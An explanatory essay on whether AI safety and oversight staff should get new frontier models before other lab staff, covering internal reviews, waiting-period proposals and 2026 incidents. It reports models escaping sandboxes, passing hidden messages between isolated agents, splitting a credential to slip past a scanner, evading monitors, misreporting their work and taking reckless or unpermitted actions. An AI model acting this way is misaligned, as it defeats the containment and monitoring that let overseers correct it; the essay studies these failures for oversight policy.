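# Should AI safety and oversight staff get frontier AI tools before everyone else?

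## Who the overseers are and what early access gives them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their staff usually work with a new model for weeks or months before any customer can. This is usually called internal deployment. Researchers and engineers use the new model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, while everyone outside the company has only older models.

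Overseers are people whose job is to test, monitor, attack or secure AI systems. They work for AI labs, independent organisations and governments. People who follow AI safety disagree about whether overseers should get a new model before the rest of a lab's staff, at the same time, or without any special access.

Suppose a lab has just finished training a model. Several hundred researchers want it for their own projects. The safety team has barely tested it, the security team has to keep anyone from stealing it, two or three outside organisations have agreements to examine it, and a government agency expects a look before release. Computing capacity is short, so giving one group more time with the model leaves less for the others. Anthropic now faces a version of this choice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own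 AI research, and the company has committed to 14 days, as Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A waiting period rules out that one use but doesn't settle who should use the model in the meantime, or for what.

### The people who do the checking

Alignment testers try to find out whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including when it has the chance to do otherwise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the work into fixed tests for known problems, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that deliberately put the model under stress. A known weakness of fixed tests is that a model may recognise them and change its behaviour. Testers can get closer to real conditions by replaying records of actual work. OpenAI does this with logs from its coding assistant, Codex, according to a Japanese news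 report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. At OpenAI, some of the attackers are models. The company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the closed environment where it trains new models, or break out of that environment. A red team that works this way needs the newest model both to test it and to carry out attacks with it.

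Security staff protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and contain the model while others work on it. Their job starts before anyone outside knows the model exists. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that a thief can take the weights as soon as training has produced them, so tests just before release do little against theft. Containment can also fail early. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, an outside AI company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI never planned to release. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been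 exchanging messages by leaving files in an internal software-package service.

A related group monitors the AI agents working inside the company, mostly using software that reads what the agents do. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on a training task that involved search exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company stopped the job after two and a half hours, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

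Outside evaluators do some of the same work without a lab's commercial interest in the result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, had also published their own investigations of the July breach.

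Governments also have testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their vetting can change when everyone else gets a model. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages to allow for government vetting, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*.

### From checkpoint to public release

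A lab can give overseers access to a model before training ends by sharing checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. The labs' written safety policies already set times for evaluation during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Training continues after an early checkpoint, so the model that staff eventually use may differ from the one the testers saw. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. The auditor can then check whether the model in use is the one that was tested.

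OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, separates research from internal and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, where researchers train it, test it and use it for work. OpenAI assembled 10,000 agents at this stage to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Some of a model's heaviest use may therefore come before most of the company's employees have used it, which matters for any rule that counts time from general staff use.

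When a lab opens a model to its staff for everyday work, the model leaves the sandbox. At OpenAI it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and the company describes this step as a large change in risk. METR's chart dates Anthropic's unreleased models by the day most employees could use them, as Brinton notes in *If it's not safe for the public*. That date is easy to define, but it gives little indication of when a smaller research team or a safety team got access. In 2025 METR advised labs to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, which a safety team can do only if it gets the model before most of its colleagues.

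AI companies give some outsiders access to a model, or to its more dangerous abilities, on terms they don't offer the public. OpenAI runs vetted programmes for cyber defenders (Daybreak) and life scientists (Rosalind). Anthropic first deployed its Mythos 5 model through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software could bring catastrophe if attackers broke into it. The companies choose participants to suit each programme's purpose, so a safety research group could be left out even if its security is excellent.

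A head start is the time during which one group can use a model and others cannot. It formally ends when the model is released to the public, but by then the lab's staff may well be working with the next model. The access gap, the difference between what lab staff and outside overseers can use, can therefore persist through any number of releases.

### Studying a model and working with it

Much of the argument about early access is confused because "access" can mean either studying a model or using it to get work done. In June 2026, Cleo Nardo argued in *Model access for third-parties* that safety organisations outside the labs should have the same models as lab employees. A commenter replied that studying AI systems and working with them call for different kinds of access, and rated the two as comparably important. Nardo accepted the distinction, writing that METR having access to an OpenAI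 model could mean either, and that the post was mostly about use.

Someone who studies a model treats it as a specimen and wants to open it up. The commenter named three things that such a person needs:

- access to the model's internals, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes;
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the researcher's choice;
- prefill, which lets the researcher write the first words of the model's answer and see how it goes on.

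Reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, belong with these. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) already observed that closed releases made it hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety research. One workaround is to join the lab. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher associated with Redwood Research, worked as a contractor at Anthropic to get an employee's level of access, as he explains in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*. His project was a "model organism" of scheming, which is a model built to show a bad trait so that researchers can study it.

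People who use a model as a tool mostly don't need access to its internals. A security engineer hunting for bugs or a researcher writing monitoring software needs a model that is capable enough, fast enough and affordable in bulk. Nardo lists five things that can leave outsiders behind, from most to least serious: labs never release the model, they release it late, they restrict it with safeguards, they charge too much or cap its use, or they don't let outsiders fine-tune it. Fine-tuning comes last because a model a lab has tuned for its own coding and security work would probably serve outsiders nearly as well, though it would rank near the top for anyone who studies models.

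An organisation can have one kind of access without the other. METR and the British institute test unreleased models, but as far as Nardo knew in June, neither could use the best internal models to speed up its own research. The reverse is just as common, since anyone with a paid subscription to a strong model can work with it but cannot see its internals.

Safeguards complicate both activities. They include training that makes a model refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and monitors that interrupt dangerous work. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon learns little from a refusal, because an attacker may find a way around it. So testers ask for a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions without the usual refusals. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which a commenter quotes in the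 discussion of *Model access for third parties*, companies should give evaluation teams, as appropriate, the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The clause covers only evaluation and doesn't give anyone a right to such a model as a working tool.

Nardo guessed that safeguards would not be a major obstacle, since no outside safety researcher seemed to be complaining. Complaints then appeared in the comments. One researcher called cybersecurity filters a huge issue for work on AI control, the study of how to keep an untrustworthy AI from doing damage. A METR employee wrote that having to work permanently under the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's public model at the time, would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well AI does AI research. According to another comment, Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the strict filters on AI research, whereas OpenAI had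 given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for its pre-release evaluation. Others reported hardly any trouble, and one had used Fable for a lot of interpretability work without being blocked once. These are anecdotes from a model's first days on the market, and labs adjust their filters, but they show that safeguards can make a released model unusable for some oversight work.

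Safeguards may apply to lab staff too. Nardo expected internal models to mostly lack them, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI employees who use a model outside the sandbox are subject to the same cyber and biological classifiers as the public.

### When the checker is the slower party

Capability asymmetry means that overseers fall behind what they oversee. The AI system may act faster or know more than the staff who watch it. Or the staff who build its successor may have a better tool than the safety staff, and so work faster.

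Suppose a new model lets developers do four months' work in one, while the safety team, which has only the previous model, can do two months' work in the same time. If the amount of checking grows in step with development, the safety team will finish half of it in the first month and fall further behind each month after that. Early access to the new model would close that gap if the model helps with checking as much as with development, which is far from certain.

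The remedy is less obvious when the AI system acts faster than the people overseeing it. In the September incident, the software detected the agent within 15 minutes, and a person was looking at the case soon afterwards. Most of the delay came between that person's first look and the decision to stop. A better model might have helped them understand the case sooner. OpenAI also has a simpler remedy for slow stops, a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

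### Four answers

There are four main positions on who should have a new model in its first weeks. Some people would put overseers first; annawang, for example, would bar all internal use except safety testing for a fixed number of days. Others, including Nardo, want independent safety researchers and auditors to be able to use what lab employees use with little or no delay. A third group prefers public release to access for any select group. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would forbid labs from using any model to build a successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days. A fourth group wants the strongest models to go at first only to a small, vetted group that the government chooses or helps to choose, much as Anthropic worked with the US government when it deployed Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing.

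## How AI labs decide which staff get a new model first

OpenAI and Anthropic now test a new model's alignment before most of their employees can use it as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a code editor or web browser. Anthropic introduced its review in February 2026. OpenAI made such tests a condition of staff use later that year, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July.

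As the companies have described them, these reviews give testers time to study a model before their colleagues start relying on it. They don't give safety researchers a period to use the model for their own work before everyone else, which is what some people mean when they say overseers should go first. At OpenAI, the researchers who train a model can also use it for work in the sandbox before the review.

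### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI relies on different protections at different stages, as 日本時事新聞 explains in its summary of the company's November policy. During training, OpenAI depends mainly on the sandbox and monitoring. It can't yet count on the model to behave well, because the model hasn't finished its safety training, and nobody reviews its huge number of actions one by one. Once employees use the model for everyday work, the sandbox is gone and OpenAI has to depend much more on the model's alignment, so it tests alignment just before that step.

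The review covers both the model and its safeguards. Besides replaying old Codex sessions, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction, and checks how easily its monitors can follow what the model is doing. Employees who then use the model in Codex must generally turn on Auto-Review, which flags actions that look risky and hands them back to the user.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews the alerts that its monitors raised while employees were using the model, so ordinary staff use is part of its release testing. This complicates any plan to limit early access to the safety team, because a few dozen specialists would produce far fewer alerts than a whole company.

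An internal Safety Advisory Group can check the decision at each stage. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the process and has power over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. At other times it had asked for more information before its final review.

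OpenAI thought that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's internal rules, called the Preparedness Framework, therefore required safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and limited who could access them. Monitoring software watched every session in which the model used tools and could alert a person with the power to stop the job. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, followed by "an initial period of restricted deployment" before employees in general could use it as a coding agent.

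OpenAI's account of that restricted period omits its length and the groups that took part. The first users may have included safety researchers, or the places may have gone to engineers on important projects. The steps may also differ between models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that the company's requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see".

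### What the tests missed

An earlier case shows why OpenAI wants a period of limited use as well as tests. In the first half of 2026, it gave a limited number of employees monitored access to an experimental model that could work on one problem for a very long time and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. They soon ran into behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

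In one incident, researchers had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. Earlier models had stopped when they hit the same barrier. Other contestants then used the method in their own record-setting entries.

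Another time, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered it whole. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

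OpenAI withdrew the model from staff and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that looks at whole sessions, since each step may look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, though one was an attempt to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason, which some security teams would probably take more seriously. OpenAI then gave a limited group access again.

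This is good evidence for starting with a small group and being able to withdraw the model. It is weaker evidence for giving safety staff priority, because people exposed the failures by giving the model long, difficult tasks and watching it closely, which a mathematician could do as well as safety staff.

The approach also depends on monitors that work. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

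### Two pauses and a shelved model

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped work on its strongest models. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and lasted two weeks. It covered certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, after setting new security requirements.

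The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader, covering training, evaluation and any running of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown that should have ended the job that triggered the pause failed, and the agent continued until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI said it would resume only after checking its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. It also decided to stop training the model involved and start a new run.

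OpenAI's 11-day pause gave no group of staff a head start, because it covered evaluations as well as development. A safety team that relied on the newest model for its work would have lost access for that time. Some proposals would let safety work continue while development stops. OpenAI probably paused both because its immediate worry was containment, which a safety researcher's agent could break out of as easily as anyone else's.

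On 28 September, with the pause still on, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier check. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI's stated aspiration was for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument already used in aviation and nuclear power. Safety staff can't write such a document without studying a model while it is still in training.

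On the same day, Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

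This is the best public example of early access changing a decision at a lab. If the testers had received the model on release day, customers would have found these faults first. The testers needed the model before the public did, but they didn't need it before other OpenAI staff. They studied the model, and whether they could also use it to speed up their own work made no difference to the outcome. Cancelling a release doesn't by itself end a lab's employees' access to the model. If employees keep using it, the access gap between them and outside overseers widens.

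### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The model's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, has a section on assessing its alignment before internal deployment. This was the company's first such review, according to *Section 1*, part of an outside summary of the card. The model passed, and Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026.

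During the 24-hour review, Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding assistant, while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security tested it, according to *Section 4a* of the same summary. (Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it.) *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki entry, describes about a dozen light assessments that the team ran in parallel. One tested whether the model could copy its own weights out of the company. Another looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test of dangerous abilities. The team also ran the new model on a week of real requests that employees had made to coding agents, and monitoring software checked the results.

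A small group of overseers had priority for one day, and they spent it on testing. A day is enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, but it is much less useful for finding rare failures, which were what later worried Anthropic. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes a passage of the card in which Anthropic says it came to use the model broadly, often with more freedom and less human involvement than it had allowed earlier models. The model rarely went wrong, but when it did, it tended to take reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Someone once asked it to end a single evaluation, and it shut down every evaluation job in the system despite warnings to be careful.

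Anthropic said that nearly all of the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model, and it described the final version as "greatly improved", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The incidents suggest that early versions most need checking, but they don't prove that the review let a dangerous model through, because some may have happened before it. A single review when staff start using a model won't cover the versions that replace it a few weeks later.

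Another weakness of the tests is that the model may suspect it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals and found signs that it privately considered this in about 29% of transcripts from their main set of behavioural tests. Replaying real requests, as both companies now do, may reduce the problem.

Anthropic has more recently committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a model for its own AI research. That is much longer than this review, but it restricts only one kind of work, while the review held back agentic tools in general. Anthropic has also been less willing than OpenAI to pause. In August 2026, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

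### Models without their safeguards

An internal review does less good if employees then run the model without the public version's protections. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the AI policy think tank GovAI, say this has often happened. Chan told reporters in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that labs had not put internal safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, *Fortune*). He thought that running models with their cyber safeguards off and doing too little red-teaming might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, though he didn't name one. He and Manning had just published a paper on AI that speeds up its own development, written with OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and others.

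The companies' statements partly support him. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. After a later check, it concluded that the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the break-in. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring and classifiers used on the public versions.

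All of these incidents happened during tests, and testers often have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since they learn little from a refusal. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary employees than Chan's general warning might suggest. But they are a problem for the idea that giving overseers a model first is the cautious choice, because the first tests of a new model's hacking ability may involve its least restricted version, when nobody knows what it will do. If safety staff get the model first, their workplace needs the strongest containment in the company.

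Tests before public release wouldn't have helped here because, as METR noted in 2025, they don't catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

Access to a model is of little use without the computing power to run it. In 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team never received the full amount, according to Longterm Wiki, and OpenAI dissolved it well before the four years were up.

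A right to early access could fail in the same way. A lab could let its safety researchers use a new model on the first day but give them so little computing capacity that the product teams would get far more use out of it. OpenAI's 20% pledge also applied to a fixed amount of compute while the company's total supply kept growing, so even if fully honoured, it would have covered a shrinking share of that total.

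OpenAI again moved resources towards safety in August 2026. The Deep View reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Alex Heath of *TIME* that the slowdown in training had redirected a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the shift to the model that had escaped its sandbox. The shift may have helped OpenAI's overseers more than getting a new model a few days early would have. But "significant" is even harder for an outsider to check than 20%, and OpenAI can move the computing power back once concern about the accident fades.

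### What the law requires

Most of the rules in this section are the companies' own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards for Astra's internal use, is a company policy that OpenAI can rewrite. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union and notes that the company's internal practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires.

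California's AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they protect their models' weights. Before deploying a model, they must also publish details about it and a summary of their risk assessment, though staff may have been using the model for months by then. They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. A lab can meet these duties regardless of which employees get a model first.

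The European code of practice comes closer to the question, but its clause on access to models covers only evaluation.

AI companies have also made voluntary commitments to the US government under the White House Accord of September 2026. Six of them agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. OpenAI presents its agreements with four outside assessors as part of meeting its commitments, though Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised earlier. Forming a safety team doesn't guarantee its members early access to new models, because the company still has to decide when they get each one and how much computing power they get to run it.

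## The case for giving safety and security staff first use

People who want overseers to go first usually want a rule about it, so that a lab can't settle the order afresh with each model. Their writings differ in emphasis, but together they amount to this argument:

1. A new model is already risky when only a lab's own staff can use it.
2. Checking a model properly takes time.
3. Each new model speeds up the work that overseers have to check.
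4. Overseers therefore need the model before the people who build with it.

The risks of internal use and the time needed for checks are reasons to let overseers study a model first, but only the claim about speed is a reason to let them use it in their own work first.

### Risks before release

METR warned in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Testing before sale is early enough for most products, such as cars, because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. With an AI model, an employee might secretly misuse it before release. An agent pursuing unintended goals might sabotage later research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR compared this to research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long before there is any product.

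Much of this was a forecast at the time. The Hugging Face break-in later confirmed the basic point, since an unreleased model harmed another company. But it happened during an evaluation, which is work overseers do themselves, so giving them first use doesn't remove the danger. It would only make the first group of users smaller and probably more careful.

A head start also doesn't prevent theft, since a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. METR therefore wanted labs to forecast what a model would be able to do and to improve their security before training it. METR advised testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, which supports studying a model early, but it didn't argue that safety researchers should have the model as a tool before their colleagues.

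### How long checks take

annawang expects checks to need more time as models work in swarms, remember earlier sessions and take on longer tasks. If a model starts to cut corners only on the fourth day of a job, a 24-hour review like Anthropic's can't catch it.

Extra time helps less if the model knows it is being tested. *Joey KL's Shortform* argues that frontier models have recently become much more aware of this, so tests provide less assurance than they did. It proposes introducing models gradually and learning from real use. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model fits this, because staff discovered the model's worst habits while using it for research.

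Somebody has to give a new model real work before a lab can trust it, and safety and security staff could do that themselves. If they had the model look for vulnerabilities in the lab's network or write monitoring software, they would see how it behaves on real tasks. They would probably also watch it more closely than a product team with a deadline. This is a good argument for letting them work with a model early, even if the only goal is to test it.

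### Whether overseers need the model first

In September, Amodei (2026) made a version of the argument about speed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that labs should slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". A developer with a better model can run more experiments and write more code, all of which somebody has to check.

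This shows that overseers need good tools, but they may not need them before everyone else. A head start matters most for work that overseers must finish before developers begin. A monitor for the new model's agents has to be running when the agents start work. A security team would rather use the new model to search for weaknesses in the company's systems before thousands of copies are working in them. Other safety research has no such deadline, so equal access would serve it nearly as well.

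A few weeks with a better model may be worth little to overseers. Gould and Bostock tested waiting periods before developers could use new models, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with the best model they already had, which was only slightly behind. If developers lose little by using the old model for two months, overseers don't gain much by having the new one during that time. They would gain more if the new model could do something useful for oversight that the old one couldn't do at all.

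### annawang's waiting period

On 11 November 2026, annawang proposed a fixed period of safety testing before any internal use. It would work like this:

1. A legislature sets the length of the wait, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90.
2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and files each one's hash with an auditor.
3. From that day, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The developer may go on training it.
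4. When the wait is over, staff can use that checkpoint for other work.
5. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. The legislature or a standards body must then confirm or revoke the permission.

The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A developer that wrongly treated a family as exempt would face a penalty. Models below a certain level of ability would always be exempt, so that the rule didn't cover many harmless models.

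annawang would let training continue during the wait, which may look like a loophole, because stopping it could cause two problems. Developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, because each one would hold them up. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods in the meantime, then apply them all at once when training resumed, which could produce a sudden jump in ability.

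Take a lab that files three checkpoints of one model in March, with a 10-day wait:

| Checkpoint | Hash filed | Safety testing only | Other work allowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 1–10 March | 11 March |
| B | 8 March | 8–17 March | 18 March |
| C (final) | 20 March | 20–29 March | 30 March |

Developers can start using A on 11 March, while the testers are still testing B. When the lab files C on 20 March, the developers have already had B for two days. The testers then get ten days alone with C, the finished model, while the developers use B, which is only 12 days older. With a 90-day wait, nobody outside the testing team could use A until 30 May or C until 18 June, and developers would spend the spring using the lab's previous model.

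Suppose that on 22 March, agents running on B begin to damage the company's systems, and C is the only model good enough to stop them. The auditor could release C that day for this one job. Everyone else would still wait until 30 March.

The example also shows that testers may have to examine several checkpoints at once. They have two between 8 and 10 March, and a lab that filed one every day would soon have ten under test. Filing more often gives developers a recent version sooner, but each version gets less attention from testers. annawang mentions that the clock could instead start with any checkpoint similar enough to the one that staff will eventually use. That would spare testers some repetition, but somebody would have to decide what counts as similar.

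The rule gives overseers first access for study only. A security engineer who wanted to use C to fix bugs in the company's network would have to wait until 30 March with everyone else, unless there was an emergency.

### Amodei's speed limit and the nine-month rule

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Amodei describes a range from using AI to filter training data, which labs have done for years, to a model that builds its successor without anyone understanding how. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

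Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days from the end of training. During that time, the company will not apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the essay as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security staff can still use the model, and that Amodei calls the company's new measures experiments, with no promise that they are permanent.

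This lets overseers work with the model before the people who build its successor, but it doesn't put them ahead of anyone else. The finance department could get the model on the same day as the security team, and if computing power is short, the company decides who gets it. Patel would also require that the public have the model during the wait.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a much longer wait as one of several options for slowing AI down by law. Companies could do AI research and development only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. One purpose is to delay when an AI can sabotage research or shape the next model to its own ends. The group would "ideally" exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Without them, a lab's safety researchers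 would have to work with models at least nine months old, like its developers, while customers might already have something newer.

| Rule | Length | What the lab may not do with the model | Can overseers work with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Anything except safety testing | No, only study it |
| Amodei | 60–90 days at first | Improve future frontier models | Yes |
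| Anthropic's current practice | 14 days | Research on making future models more capable | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | About nine months | AI research and development | Only if the law makes an exception |

A lab could follow both annawang's rule and Amodei's. In the example above, testers would have checkpoint C to themselves until 29 March. Safety and security staff could work with it from 30 March, and developers could use it to build a successor from 19 May, 60 days after training ended. Overseers then wouldn't have to rely on an untested model, an advantage that neither rule has alone.

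Short waits look like a weak way to slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both estimates are medians from very wide ranges. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, estimates that a 14-day wait for each of six more generations of Claude would add at most 84 days.

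Overseers would gain more than the delay itself, though, because for part of each generation they would work with a better model than the developers have. How much that helps depends on how well they use the time.

### Putting AI labour into safety

The case for first use is part of a broader argument that AI systems should do a large amount of safety work, starting early. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the general case in *AI for AI safety* (2025). AI can help people make AI safer as well as more capable, and he wants a major effort to use AI for safety while it is good enough to help but not yet able to overpower people. Forethought, a research organisation, has similarly argued for speeding up the AI tools that are most useful against existential risk.

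If AI does most of the research at a lab, the size of the safety team matters less than how much AI labour it can direct. That amount depends on computing power as well as early access, so a shortage of computing power like the one OpenAI's Superalignment team had would matter even more.

Anthropic offers some evidence that this kind of work is already useful. Parekh reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding. The count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or whether older models would have found them. It does show that security staff have plenty of work for a model on the day they get it, as cyber defenders outside the labs also found when they had early access to Mythos.

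Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a more desperate situation, in which developers are in a great rush and can't buy more time. The author thinks their best option would probably be to hand safety decisions over to AI systems barely capable enough for the job. This would be hugely risky, and the author would much rather have more time, but people could improve the odds by using large amounts of supervised AI labour beforehand. On this view, a few extra weeks with a strong model could be very valuable if they came at the right moment.

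Giving a new model safety work is risky because the model may be misaligned. It could write a monitor with a hidden gap, or quietly do a poor job of research meant to catch models like itself. Safety staff who use a model on its first day might therefore give an untrustworthy system the company's most sensitive work. They could instead use the previous model, which the lab knows better. It would be less capable than the model it was checking, but that may not matter for many jobs, such as reading logs or looking for ordinary software bugs.

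### The cost to a lab's lead

The usual objection to any wait is that competitors won't wait too. Anthropic adopted 14 days although its chief executive recommended at least 60. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the gap to pressure from investors and the race with other labs. According to Parekh, Amodei noted that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and China is rarely more than six to twelve months behind them. A 90-day wait could use up a lab's whole lead. Each day of waiting would set a lab back more under annawang's rule than under Amodei's, because staff couldn't use the model for ordinary engineering or for building its successor.

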